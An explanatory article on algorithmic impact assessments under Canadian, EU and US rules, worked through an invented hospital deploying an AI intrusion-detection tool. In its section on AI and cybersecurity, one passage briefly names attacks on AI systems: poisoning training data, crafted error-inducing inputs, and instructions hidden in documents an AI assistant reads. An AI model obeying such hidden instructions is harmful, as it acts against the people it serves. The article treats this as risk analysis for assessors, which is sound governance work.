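# Algorithmic impact assessments before deployment, with cybersecurity as the worked case, and their link to monitoring in use

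## What an algorithmic impact assessment is

An algorithmic impact assessment is a written examination of how an AI system is likely to affect people and the services they depend on, and of the measures that address those effects. An organisation completes it before deploying the system and updates it afterwards. For example, a city that wants to use software to rank housing applicants would record whom the software scores, what happens to a family ranked too low, how that family can object, and which official is responsible for the result.

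Two organisations usually contribute to the assessment. The developer, which EU law calls the provider, builds the system or puts it on the market. The deployer uses the system in its own work. One organisation can be both, as when a tax authority writes its own fraud-detection software. When they are separate, the developer knows how it trained and tested the system, while the deployer knows the setting in which the system will be used and the people it will affect.

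A system goes through design, development, testing, purchase (if the deployer buys it), deployment, use with updates, and retirement. If the assessment takes place at the design stage, its findings can still change what the developer builds, but the assessors have only a plan to judge. Just before deployment, they can examine the real product, but contracts and budgets leave less room for changes.

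### Where the idea came from

Algorithmic impact assessments are modeled on environmental law. Since 1970, the US National Environmental Policy Act has required federal agencies to examine how a proposed project would affect its surroundings before they approve it. *Assembling Accountability*, a report on impact assessments in several fields by the New York research institute Data & Society, describes a case from 2014 in which Anadarko Petroleum needed a permit from the Bureau of Land Management to drill dozens of gas wells across 1,840 acres of federal land in Wyoming. The company hired consultants, who recorded the state of the air, soil and water, looked for threatened species and archaeological remains, graded each expected effect by severity and proposed ways to reduce it. They also compared the plan with a smaller one and with no drilling at all. The Bureau published their impact statement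 and took public comments before it issued the permit.

Reisman, Schultz and colleagues (2018), in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, carried this procedure over to the software that public agencies use to make or support decisions. They wrote for the AI Now Institute, another New York research group, when few US agencies had any explicit duty to disclose such systems. Environmental statements had not ended environmental damage, they conceded, but had made federal agencies more attentive to it. Their proposal has five elements:

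- The agency assesses its own existing and proposed systems.
- Outside researchers get access to the systems and track their effects over time.
- The agency tells the public about a system before acquiring it.
- The public can comment.
- People can challenge an inadequate assessment or a harmful use that the agency has failed to correct.

The agency would renew the assessment on a regular schedule, perhaps every two years.

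Reisman and colleagues put the assessment before the purchase because an agency can still negotiate or refuse before it signs a contract. They also wanted it to cover systems that an agency acquires without buying them. The data analysis company Palantir had given its platform to the New Orleans police for free, which made the arrangement less visible to the city council. After journalists exposed it, the mayor's office let the contract lapse.

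Canada made the assessment compulsory for its federal government. The Treasury Board, which sets management rules for federal departments, launched its directive on automated decisions on 4 March 2019, and new systems have had to comply since 1 April 2020, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*. Under the 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the assessment is meant to show institutions the risks of their automated systems so that they can lower them, and to match oversight and reporting to the kind of system. It is a scored online questionnaire. Current guidance in the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has departments complete it at the start of design and again before the system goes live, to check that the answers describe what they built. Departments then review it on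 a schedule and whenever the system's functions or scope change.

Canadian departments must publish the result, as Reisman and colleagues wanted. The 2023 directive also gives people a way to contest a decision about them, but it does not provide a public comment period for the assessment itself. In *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability* (2021), Metcalf, Moss and colleagues discussed a complaint from Canadian critics that a scored yes-or-no form is shallow, since a department can complete it without explaining how the system works. The complaint was about an early version of the form. In 2025 the Government of Canada added more detailed questions about systems and algorithms, and more space for explaining impacts.

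Most practical examples now come from three regimes. Canada's directive covers automated decisions in federal departments. The European Union's AI Act places its strictest requirements, short of prohibition, on high-risk AI systems, which qualify through their use or the product they belong to. Article 27 of the Act requires certain deployers to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before first use. In the United States, the White House budget office sets minimum risk management practices for federal uses of AI that it classes as high-impact.

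### Impacts and harms

Researchers in this field distinguish an impact, which is an effect that assessors have defined in measurable form, from a harm, which is what a person suffers. In an example from Data & Society, the impact is a hiring algorithm's different error rates for men and women, and the harm is unfair exclusion from the job.

Metcalf and colleagues argue that the parties to an assessment construct its impacts. Accountability, they reason, requires an actor who must explain a system and a forum, such as a regulator, that can judge the explanation and demand changes. The two can deal with each other only through categories that both accept. Those categories become the "impacts" and stand in for harms that vary with each person's circumstances. Environmental assessors, on this account, estimate how much a project will add to the pollutants in a river but do not measure the illness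 of someone who drinks from it. If the categories are badly chosen, an organisation can improve every figure in its assessment and leave people no better off.

The gap can narrow with time. Data & Society notes that decades of litigation, legislation and research have broadened what a US environmental impact statement may contain, which can now include effects on human health. Algorithmic assessments have had far fewer years to develop in this way.

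Metcalf and colleagues also describe a case in which the gap stayed wide. In 2018 Facebook and a consultancy, Business for Social Responsibility, assessed Facebook's effect on human rights in Myanmar. The consultants listed effects on rights such as security, privacy and free expression. Under security, they included the possibility that accounts inciting violence would escape detection and removal. Their report mentions genocide twice and does not cover the refugee crisis in which 650,000 Rohingya fled to Bangladesh. Facebook did remove accounts with links to the Myanmar military, partly because of the assessment and partly because of public pressure. But the consultants worked after the event, and no outside authority could order the company to act on their findings. The case is therefore strongest as evidence against assessments that a company commissions about itself.

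Metcalf and colleagues still support measurement, because an institution cannot easily act on what it cannot describe. They want assessors to keep their measures as close as possible to actual harms, draw on several kinds of expertise and on the people affected, and keep checking whether the measures are adequate.

A system can also do harm without making any error, a problem that Data & Society calls the specification dilemma. Face recognition software can lead to a wrongful arrest when it makes a false match, but even if it matches every face correctly, it can deter people from attending a demonstration, a harm that accuracy tests will not reveal.

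### Ten components

Data & Society compared five established kinds of impact assessment (fiscal, environmental, human rights, data protection and privacy) to find out what an assessment needs to hold anyone to account. It found ten components common to all five.

- **Sources of legitimacy:** the law or recognised norm that gives the assessment its force.
- **Actors and forum:** those who must account for the system, and the body that can judge the account and demand changes.
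- **Catalysing event:** whatever sets off an assessment, such as an application for a permit.
- **Time frame:** whether the work takes place before the project or after it, and whether anyone repeats it.
- **Public access:** who may read the results and the evidence behind them.
- **Public consultation:** who may contribute while the work is under way.
- **Method:** the techniques for foreseeing how a system will operate in the real world.
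- **Assessors:** the people who do the work, and how independent they are of both actor and forum.
- **Impacts:** the effects that stand in for harms in the assessment.
- **Harms and redress:** what people suffer, and how they can obtain a remedy.

Each component can fail in its own way. An assessment can come too early, before the developer has settled important features. A forum can lack the power to order changes. An organisation that acts as its own forum tends to decide for itself what compliance means, reducing the exercise to box-ticking. Data & Society judged that no algorithmic assessment proposed or adopted so far dealt adequately with all ten components. It did not recommend any single arrangement of them, because it expected none to suit every application.

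### How it differs from other assessments

Organisations already make several other assessments of their systems. These assessments differ in whom they protect, but some of the evidence overlaps. For instance, a list of the data that a tool reads is useful in nearly all of them.

| Assessment | Who does it | When | Whose interests it protects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic impact assessment | Usually the deployer | Before deployment, with later updates | People whom the system affects, and the services they rely on |
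| Data protection impact assessment | The organisation responsible for the data processing | Before processing that is likely to create high risk | People whose data the organisation processes |
| Conformity assessment | The developer, in some cases with an independent body | Before sale or first use | Users and the public, through requirements on the product |
| Audit | An internal team, a hired firm or independent researchers | Often once the system is running | Depends on who ordered the audit and why |
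| Security risk assessment | The organisation's security staff | During development, and again as threats change | Chiefly the organisation itself |

The algorithmic impact assessment most closely resembles the data protection impact assessment, which EU data protection law requires. The latter applies to companies as well as public bodies. Reisman and colleagues objected that organisations do not share it with the public and that it has no built-in review by outside researchers. One of the 24 privacy professionals who took part in *The State of the Practice in Privacy Impact Assessments* (2026) said that it may nonetheless cover more AI systems than the AI Act's own assessment, because AI systems frequently handle personal data and the Act's assessment covers a more limited category of systems. Six other participants worried about how the new AI rules would affect their existing practice,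 and the difficulty of carrying out additional assessments came up in those discussions.

The amended AI Act defines a conformity assessment as the process of demonstrating that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements (text set out by the law firm Osborne Clarke in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The assessment concerns the product. A system can pass and still suit a particular workplace badly, because the developer cannot examine every place where a customer might install it.

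Auditors have a narrower task than impact assessors. They establish how a system functions and whether its description is accurate. Watkins, Moss and colleagues (2021), in *Governing Algorithmic Systems with Impact Assessments*, credit this distinction to the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, and the charity DataKind UK. *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026), a study of social media audits, describes the typical steps. Auditors choose a question, write scenarios that combine user profiles with user actions, have bots or people act them out, record how the platform responds and report the results. The study also warns that traditional audits suit static systems, whereas a platform's algorithms keep changing.

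In an ordinary security risk assessment, staff look for ways an attacker or a fault could damage the organisation's systems and data, and choose protections to match. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat requires security risk assessments during development as a separate duty from the algorithmic impact assessment. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* lists the privacy and security assessments as other documents a department may have to update after significantly modifying a system.

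### Where AI meets cybersecurity

"AI and cybersecurity" can mean four things. Defenders use AI to watch networks, sort alerts and block intruders, and a mistake can lock out legitimate users. Operators of critical infrastructure, such as power grids and waterworks, use AI to help run the service, and a fault can interrupt supply even without an attacker. Attackers also target AI systems by corrupting the data a model learns from, crafting inputs that cause it to make errors, or hiding instructions in a document that an AI assistant will process. Finally, general-purpose models can find or exploit flaws in software, which helps both the people who fix the flaws and the people who use them to break in.

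A deployer can assess a defensive tool or an infrastructure system in the place where it will run. An assessment should cover attacks on the AI itself whenever somebody has a reason to manipulate the system. A general-purpose model's hacking ability is mainly for its developer to assess, because each deployer sees only a fraction of the model's uses. One purchase can involve several of these concerns. For example, intruders may use a general-purpose model to attack a defensive tool.

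### The hospital case

The worked example is an invented hospital group that wants to buy an AI tool to monitor its network for signs of intrusion. The network produces 2 million events a day, such as logins, file transfers and connections between machines. About 20 of them, or one in 100,000, are malicious. The outside vendor that built the tool is the developer, and the hospital group is the deployer. The tool can isolate a device from the network or cut off a user's account without anyone approving it first.

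The case for that power is that an intruder may reach patient records before anyone reads an alert. But the tool could also cut off something a ward needs. If it isolates the workstation nurses use to check prescriptions, the minutes offline are an impact and a late dose is a harm. The patient waits just as long even if the workstation did carry malicious software.

The tool's false-positive rate, the share of harmless events it wrongly flags, is easy to confuse with its precision, the share of its alerts that are correct. When harmless events far outnumber malicious ones, a tool with a very low false-positive rate can still raise mostly false alarms. The group can measure both by running the tool in shadow mode, where it processes live data but its outputs have no effect. Residual risk is the risk that remains after safeguards are in place, and someone in the group has to decide whether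 to accept it.

A tool's performance can change after deployment even if nobody alters the tool. One cause is drift, a change over time in the data or the setting that affects how well a system performs. Here, a new model of infusion pump with unfamiliar network traffic could cause drift. The developer keeps collecting and reviewing evidence about how its product performs in use, which the AI Act calls post-market monitoring, and the hospital group monitors its own figures. The group also sets reassessment triggers, which are events or measured values, chosen in advance, that reopen the impact assessment. These could include a fall in precision below a stated level, or an update that lets the tool isolate a kind of device it previously had to leave alone.

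## Deciding whether an assessment is required

The hospital group first has to find out whether a law requires it to do an assessment. The EU's rules start from the purpose for which a developer sells a system, Canada's from the kind of decision the system helps to make, and the US federal government's from the system's effects. One set of rules can therefore cover a tool that another does not.

### Five steps under EU law

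The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) set out two routes by which a system can become high-risk under the AI Act. The product route covers AI that is itself a product under one of the EU safety laws listed in Annex I of the Act, or a safety component of such a product, if the product needs a conformity assessment by an outside body, as many medical devices do. The use route covers AI that a developer intends for one of the uses listed in Annex III, which fall into eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections.

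The Commission, the EU's executive, published the draft for comment on 19 May 2026. The draft shows how the Commission interprets the Act, but it does not bind the courts, and it predates amendments that became law in July.

A deployer can work out whether it owes a fundamental rights impact assessment in five steps.

1. **Purpose.** Read what the developer states the system is for. If the purpose includes no Annex III use, Article 27 does not apply. It does not apply to systems that are high-risk only by the product route either.
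2. **Exemption.** Check whether the developer has exempted the system. A developer may do this if the system performs only a limited task, such as sorting documents or preparing material for someone else's assessment, but never if it profiles people.
3. **Critical infrastructure.** Check whether the use falls under point 2 of Annex III. Systems in that group can be high-risk, but Article 27 leaves them out.
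4. **Deployer.** Check whether the organisation is one that Article 27 covers.
5. **Date.** Check whether the duty has begun for this particular system.

The fourth step is easy for the hospital group. Under *Article 27*, the duty falls on public bodies, on private entities that provide public services, and on anyone who uses AI to judge people's creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. *Recital 96*, one of the Act's explanatory paragraphs, gives healthcare as an example of a public service. The group is therefore covered whether it is public or private, and the remaining question is whether the tool has an Annex III use. Having an analyst approve every action would not change the answer, because in the European Commission's reading human involvement does not alter what a system is for.

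### Critical infrastructure and tools used only for security

Point 2 of Annex III covers AI used as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. Hospitals are not on that list. The draft guidelines narrow the category further, to systems used by an organisation that a member state has formally identified as critical under the Critical Entities Resilience Directive. The hospital tool is therefore outside point 2, even without considering that it is a security product.

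That fact would matter a great deal to a water company buying the same tool. Recital 55 of the Act separates safety components from cybersecurity components. The European Commission explains that a safety component directly protects the physical integrity of the infrastructure, and that a system used solely for cybersecurity does not qualify. One of its examples is an AI "honeypot", a decoy that attracts intruders and identifies and neutralises threats in real time. This suggests that a security tool does not become high-risk just because it acts by itself.

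According to the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page, a system that monitors an electricity grid's communication networks, detects suspicious traffic and alerts security staff is not high-risk. The system operates independently of the equipment that controls the physical grid. However, AI that looks for anomalies in the grid's operating data to support decisions about load distribution or shutdown is high-risk.

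Neither example fits a tool that looks for intruders and can also disconnect the computer controlling a water pump. Its only purpose is security, but it is not independent of operations. If it counted as high-risk, its developer would have to meet the Act's product requirements, but Article 27 would still exempt the water company from carrying out a fundamental rights impact assessment.

### The new definition of a safety component

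The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) rewrote the definition on which these distinctions rest. A component of a product or an AI system is now a safety component if it meets either of two tests:

- It fulfils a safety function, meaning that its developer intends it to prevent or reduce dangers to people's health and safety or to property.
- Its failure or malfunction endangers the health and safety of persons or property.

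The explanation of "safety function" is new. Legislators added it because developers could not tell from the old wording whether their systems qualified, and because they feared that the high-risk class would grow too wide. Two new paragraphs in Article 6, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), define the boundary more precisely. AI used solely for non-safety aspects of user assistance, performance optimisation, service efficiency, automation, convenience or quality control is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety. Cybersecurity is not among the excluded functions.

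This leaves it unclear whether a security tool used in infrastructure is a safety component. Under the May draft, the only test is whether the AI performs a direct protective function, while the amended Act keeps the test based on failure and gives it priority over the exclusions. A lawyer could argue that the pump-disconnecting tool is a safety component because a malfunction could interrupt the supply of clean water. An opponent could reply that recital 55 still treats security tools separately, but recitals help courts to interpret EU law and cannot override its articles. The lawyer's argument is therefore serious, and a developer selling to utilities should not treat the label "cybersecurity" as conclusive.

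The European Commission notes that the exclusion in recital 55 applies only to critical infrastructure. A cybersecurity component of another regulated product can be a safety component if its failure could endanger someone. Failure includes false alarms, missed detections, delays and drift. The danger has to be more than theoretical, and inconvenience or a minor loss of service is not enough.

The hospital group's vendor sells a network monitor that is separate from any medical device. If a manufacturer instead built the same detection software into an infusion pump, a false alarm could stop the pump from receiving a changed dose and harm the patient quite directly. The software would then probably be a safety component, and it would be high-risk if the pump needed an outside conformity assessment. Its developer would then have duties, but the hospital using the pump would not owe a fundamental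 rights impact assessment, because Article 27 applies only to the use route.

### Whether the tool monitors staff

The most likely way for the hospital tool to become high-risk is through the employment area of Annex III, where point 4(b) includes AI intended to monitor and evaluate the performance and behaviour of workers. To recognise a stolen account, the tool has to learn each user's normal behaviour, such as when a nurse logs in, from which workstation, and how many records she usually opens. A sudden change may mean that somebody else has her password, or that she is looking at records she has no reason to see.

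In its draft, the European Commission reads point 4(b) broadly. Either monitoring or evaluation is enough, and "behaviour" can include whether employees follow workplace rules, with employee risk profiling as an example. But the draft excludes tools that an employer uses "purely and exclusively" to guard its property and other assets, or for safety or medical purposes. On that reading, the hospital tool falls outside point 4(b) as long as the group uses it only to protect its network and data.

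That condition would be easy to breach. The security team might start sending managers a monthly list of the employees with the highest risk scores, and managers might begin to use it in appraisals. The tool would then serve a second purpose, and the exclusion would no longer apply. Exporting the scores to separate personnel software would not avoid this, because the draft treats linked AI systems as one when their combined purpose is a high-risk use.

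The developer also could not rely on the exemption for limited tasks, because a system with an Annex III use does not qualify if it profiles people. Under the definition that the AI Act borrows from data protection law, profiling is automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as reliability, behaviour or movements. A risk score for a named employee fits that definition. Profiling alone does not make a system high-risk if it has no Annex III use.

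Who has to act depends on who introduced the new purpose. If the vendor advertises staff scoring as a feature, the vendor has put a high-risk system on the market and the hospital group must carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment. If the group adds that purpose itself, Article 25 of the Act makes the group the provider, with all of a developer's duties. The original vendor must then normally supply documentation and technical access, but the amended text reproduced by the Future of Life Institute exempts a vendor that had clearly specified that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system.

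The group therefore has a practical reason to forbid using security scores in personnel decisions, and to restrict access to the scores accordingly. The tool could still warn a nurse that she is about to send a file to the wrong address, because the draft does not treat a tool as high-risk if it supports workers in their tasks and reports possible problems only to the worker concerned.

### The data protection impact assessment

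Article 35 of the General Data Protection Regulation already requires a data protection impact assessment before any processing of personal data that is likely to create a high risk to people's rights and freedoms. This duty has no exception for security tools, and it applies whether or not a system is high-risk under the AI Act or contains AI at all.

In 2017, EU data protection authorities published guidance listing nine warning signs, and advised that any two of them will usually make an assessment necessary. The signs include systematic monitoring and data about people in a weak position to object, such as employees. The authorities' examples include a company that systematically monitors its employees' workstations and internet activity. The hospital tool does much the same on a network that also carries patient data, so the group should plan to do this assessment before it switches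 the tool on, even for a trial on live data.

If the group must later carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment as well, the amended Article 27 allows it, as the deployer, to refer to the relevant parts of its data protection assessment or copy them across.

### When the EU duties begin

According to the official text of the amending regulation, most of the rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Legislators postponed them because technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up the authorities that would enforce the rules.

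| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 27 July 2026 | The amending regulation enters into force |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules begin for Annex III uses, including the duty in Article 27 |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules begin for AI in products covered by Annex I |
| 2 August 2030 | Developers and deployers of older high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply |

The European Union exempts a system already on the market before the relevant start date from the high-risk rules unless its design changes significantly from that date. The exemption applies to the type and model, so a vendor that sold one copy before the deadline can go on selling identical copies afterwards. A private hospital could buy a staff-scoring tool in 2028 without having to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment, provided that the model was first sold in 2026 and its design has not changed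 significantly. However, vendors update security products constantly, and at some point an update may amount to a significant change.

On 16 November 2026, the European Commission published a draft questionnaire for the assessment and a draft notice on which deployers must make one. The Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment* confirms the date of 2 December 2027 and invites comments until 15 January 2027.

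The journal article *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU's AI Act* argues that Article 27 sets a minimum for public-sector deployers, whereas developers' obligations are the same throughout the Union. If so, a member state could require its public hospitals to assess a security tool even where the Act does not.

### Canada

The Canadian directive applies when a federal department uses an automated system to make, or help make, an administrative decision about a client. Such a decision affects someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. For example, it may determine whether a person receives a benefit or a company receives a licence. Isolating an infected laptop is not this kind of decision, so most network defence falls outside the directive.

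The hospital group would also be outside the requirement simply because it is not a federal department. A department that ran the same tool would need to reconsider whether an assessment was required if the tool's output began to affect clients' cases. For example, the tool might flag logins to a benefits website as fraudulent, and officials might suspend payments on that basis. Even if the software had not changed, it would now be contributing to a decision about a client's entitlement.

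### The United States

Federal agencies follow memorandum M-25-21, which the White House budget office issued in April 2025. Under the memorandum, AI is high-impact, with or without human oversight, when its output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. These include effects on civil rights and privacy, on access to services such as education, housing and credit, on human health and safety, and on critical infrastructure. Agencies must complete an impact assessment for high-impact AI, one of the minimum practices they had to have in place by April 2026.

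The memorandum also lists uses that agencies must presume to be high-impact. One is controlling the safety-critical functions of critical infrastructure, such as dams, electrical grids, water systems and traffic control. Others concern medical care and employment. An agency may conclude that a listed use does not meet the definition, but it must document its reasons.

This test could apply to the hospital tool if a federal hospital bought it, such as one run by the Department of Veterans Affairs. When the tool isolates a workstation without approval, its output is the only basis for the action, and on some wards this could significantly affect patients' safety. The memorandum excludes national security systems but has no general exclusion for cybersecurity. It does not bind ordinary private hospitals.

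In 2024, Colorado became the first state to pass a broad law on high-risk AI. As passed, the law required deployers to complete impact assessments for systems that make, or are a substantial factor in making, "consequential decisions" about matters such as employment, housing, insurance and health care. It excluded cybersecurity technology, firewalls and anti-malware software unless they made such a decision or were a substantial factor in making it. The exclusion would have covered the hospital tool in its ordinary work, but not if managers had used its scores to dismiss people. Legislators later postponed the law's start from 1 February to 30 June 2026. Many published summaries describe the 2024 text, so a deployer in Colorado should work from the current statute.

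### The argument over exempting security tools

Supporters of an exemption can argue first that assessments take too long. An intruder who has taken over one machine may reach others within the hour, and a hospital under attack cannot wait for a committee. Vendors also change their detection rules so often that assessing each change would never end.

The argument is strong in an emergency but much weaker for a planned purchase, which takes months anyway. The risk to patients comes mainly from what the tool is allowed to disconnect, which changes far less often than its detection rules, so an assessor does not have to examine every rule. A separate provision can cover emergencies. For example, M-25-21 lets an agency's chief AI officer waive a minimum practice, with written reasons, if following it would increase overall risk or seriously impede critical operations. Unlike a blanket exemption,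 a waiver leaves a record of who decided and why.

The second concern is secrecy. A thorough assessment of the hospital tool would state which devices it never isolates and what kinds of attack it tends to miss, and both would help an intruder. That is a good reason not to publish those details, but the group's own staff still need them written down. EU deployers have to report the results of a fundamental rights impact assessment to a market surveillance authority, so a regulator can learn of the findings without the hospital making its weak points public. The European Commission suggests a similar arrangement for infrastructure operators, who can require high-risk compliance in a contract without telling the vendor that the state has designated them as critical.

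The third argument, that security law already covers what an impact assessment would, is only partly right. In the EU, the NIS2 Directive requires many hospitals to manage security risks and report serious incidents, and the Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for products. A good security risk assessment will also consider outages, including some that the hospital's own defences cause. But these laws mainly deal with the security of networks and products, and do little to address whether a doctor can quickly challenge a mistaken lockout or whether managers are quietly using security data to judge their staff.

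The deeper objection to the exemptions is that they are based on a tool's purpose rather than the harm it can do. A nurse in intensive care loses the use of a workstation whether a security product or a scheduling program disconnects it. Purpose is easier to establish in advance, which matters to a developer who must classify a product before selling it. Still, it would be better to distinguish tools that only raise alerts from tools that can cut people or machines off. There is a reasonable case for exempting tools that only raise alerts, but exempting the others removes the assessment where a false alarm has immediate consequences.

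### When to assess voluntarily

On the facts so far, the hospital group owes a data protection impact assessment in the EU and no algorithmic impact assessment under any of these regimes, unless it is a US federal hospital. It can still choose to make one. A voluntary assessment is worth the staff time if any of the following is true:

- The tool can disconnect a device or account that people depend on, and nobody has to approve the action first.
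- Somebody wrongly cut off would have no quick way to regain access.
- The tool keeps scores or behavioural records about identifiable employees.
- The deployer expects to give the tool wider powers later.

A spam filter that moves suspicious messages to a folder where staff can retrieve them meets none of these conditions, so the ordinary security and privacy checks should be enough. The hospital tool clearly meets the first and may meet the others.

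The group can use an existing method. *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)*, from the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL) and the Danish Institute for Human Rights, divides the work into five phases. It is meant chiefly for public bodies that deploy high-risk systems, but any organisation can use it. Much of the material will come from the data protection assessment that the group has to do anyway.

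Whatever the group decides, it should record why it believes no law required the assessment and which facts that belief depends on. In this case, the facts are that the tool protects only the network and its data, managers do not receive staff scores, and the software is not part of a medical device. If any of these changes, the group has to repeat the legal steps.

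## Who carries out the assessment and who reviews it

No law dictates how the hospital group does its voluntary assessment, so the group can choose who writes and who checks it. The people who know the tool best usually have a reason to want it approved, while people with no stake in it have to learn from others how it works.

### Deployer, developer or outsider

The deployer usually leads the assessment because the effects of a security tool depend heavily on where it runs. If the tool isolates a workstation in a hospital's billing office, a clerk loses an afternoon of work, but if it isolates one in the pharmacy, staff may be unable to check whether two drugs interact. The vendor's software treats both as computers with suspicious traffic. The hospital group, as the deployer, knows which is which, who is on duty overnight to reverse a mistake, and whether the ward has a paper procedure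 to use in the meantime, and it can change those arrangements.

The arguments for a developer-led assessment are technical knowledge and scale. The developer can redesign the product, and one good assessment could serve hundreds of customers, including small hospitals with no AI specialist. Article 27 of the AI Act lets a deployer rely, in similar cases, on an assessment the developer has already made. But the developer earns money from each sale and has never seen the pharmacy. A deployer should ask for the developer's test results and other documents and use them as evidence in its own assessment.

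The deployer and the developer both want the project to succeed, which is the main argument for bringing in outsiders. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for assessors from outside the team that designs, develops and deploys a system. The assessor interviews the people involved, from managers to end users, compares the project with a list of good practices and recommends improvements. The researchers acknowledge that, as in audits, internal reviewers may have conflicts of interest, while outsiders may not get access to critical information.

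The research team tried the method on a document-tagging tool at a large private firm and on a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance, and interviewed six experts about the method. The team reports that it was usable in both organisations and identified problems specific to each system. Because the team ran both trials itself, they are stronger evidence for the method's workability than for the claim that outsiders find more problems than a good internal team would.

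Most deployers should therefore lead the assessment themselves and pay an outsider to review it. A full third-party assessment is worth the extra cost if nobody in the organisation can question the vendor's technical claims, or if the organisation badly needs a particular answer, perhaps because it has already signed the contract.

### Who is answerable

An analyst may fill in the form, but someone more senior must answer for its contents. The three regimes assign that responsibility differently.

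| | Canada | European Union | US federal government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who answers for the assessment | The assistant deputy minister responsible for the program | The deployer, as an organisation | The official who signs to accept the risk, within a process that the chief AI officer oversees |
| Independent review before use | Experts whom the department selects, from impact level 2 upwards | None under Article 27 | A reviewer inside the agency who took no part in development |

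An assistant deputy minister is a senior civil servant, not a politician. The 2023 text of Canada's directive allowed a department's head to name someone else in that official's place. The Government of Canada says the June 2025 amendments were meant partly to strengthen senior-level accountability. Departments must now approve their assessments as well as review and update them, and the assistant deputy minister's name goes on the form.

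The AI Act lets the deployer choose who is responsible for the assessment. An EU hospital required to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment could assign it to its medical director, its head of IT or a committee. A committee would be the weakest choice, because each member can assume that another has checked the difficult parts.

*Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (M-25-21, Executive Office of the President, 2025) requires each agency head to name a chief AI officer, who sets up the process for identifying high-impact uses, tracks them centrally and arranges their independent review. Other officials, at the lowest appropriate level of the agency, accept the risk of particular uses. The largest agencies must also have a governance board, chaired by an official at about the level of deputy secretary, with the chief AI officer as vice-chair.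 Its members must include people responsible for cybersecurity, privacy, civil rights, legal advice and budgets.

The memorandum gives the chief AI officer two jobs that can conflict, promoting the adoption of AI throughout the agency and overseeing compliance with rules that might slow it down. The Canadian arrangement has a similar weakness because the assistant deputy minister runs the program that is expected to benefit from the system.

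### The hospital team

The Government of Canada's guidance recommends a team with expertise in the people a system serves, the organisation's processes, its data and the system's design. The hospital group needs six kinds of member.

| Member | What this person can see that the others cannot |
|---|---|
| Security operations | How analysts handle an alert at night, how long reconnecting a device takes, and what an intruder could do in the meantime |
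| Clinical operations | Which devices patients depend on, and how long a ward can manage without them |
| Privacy | What the tool records about staff and patients, who can search those records, and how long the group keeps them |
| Legal | Which duties apply, and what the contract lets the group inspect or switch off |
| Staff representatives | How people really use the computers, and what they fear the tool will be used for |
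| Vendor contact | How the detection works, which settings customers can change, and what went wrong elsewhere |

The members need to meet because they can see some risks only by combining what they know. Suppose nurses on one ward leave a shared workstation logged in under a colleague's name at shift changes, since logging in again takes two minutes. A security analyst might suspect that an account active for 20 hours had been stolen. The staff representative knows the innocent explanation, and the clinical manager knows that cutting off the account would stop the whole ward from reading prescriptions. The group can then fix the slow login before the tool starts cutting off accounts that staff share to avoid it.

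The vendor contact should answer questions and correct technical errors but have no vote on how serious a risk is. A head of security who chose the product should not chair the team. A patient safety manager with enough authority to get answers from both departments would be a better chair.

Lawyers should join the assessment early. Canadian departments have to consult their lawyers from the concept stage, before buying or building anything. A lawyer who first sees the hospital contract after the group has signed it can point out that the group has no right to test the software, but can do little to change that.

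### Peer review in Canada

Canadian departments must have experts review any system that scores level 2 or higher on the directive's four-level impact scale. This requirement is now in subsection 6.3.7. It was in 6.3.5 when the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* (2025) came out in January 2025. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposed putting it in 6.3.6. Older citations may therefore point to a different requirement in the current directive.

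The current edition of the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* requires at least one expert and a single report at both level 2 (moderate impact) and level 3 (high impact). Level 4 requires at least two experts and at least two independent reports. The guide strongly recommends several experts at every level.

Reviewers may come from government, universities, civil society or private firms. They need a suitable security clearance and either at least five years of relevant work experience or a mix of education and experience that the department accepts. Their expertise can be technical, such as machine learning, or ethical, such as privacy or human-centred design. One person rarely has both kinds, which is a good reason to appoint two reviewers.

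The guide suggests allowing one to three months. If the review begins too early, there is no finished system to examine, and if it begins too late, the department has no time to correct anything. The work then goes as follows:

1. The reviewer compares the department's answers in the impact assessment with the evidence and confirms the impact level. If the assessment needs updating, the reviewer stops until the department has dealt with the discrepancies.
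2. The reviewer examines the data, fairness, privacy, security, the model and the department's readiness to operate the system. For software from outside the government, this includes confirming that the department has a supply chain security report from the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security.
3. The reviewer writes a report that separates major problems, which often require substantial changes before launch, from minor ones.
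4. The project lead writes a response, and the assistant deputy minister receives both documents before the launch.

The first step is particularly valuable because the impact level determines which other safeguards the directive requires. But the reviewer does not have to reproduce the system's outputs, and gets access to the model only "where possible". The department can also reject a recommendation if it explains why, so the reviewer cannot stop it from going ahead, though the review can embarrass it.

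*Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision-Making 3rd Review* (Bitar, Hall and Deshaies) includes peer review among the directive's challenges and risks, and the government added new peer review measures in 2023. Organisations outside the federal government can also use the guide, so the hospital group could adopt these steps for its own review.

### Independent review in US agencies

M-25-21 requires an independent review as part of the impact assessment for every high-impact use. The reviewer works for the agency, must not have been involved in developing the system, and looks for concerns or gaps. The agency must include any reviewer comments in the assessment. The official who accepts the risk must see these comments when making that decision, and then signs.

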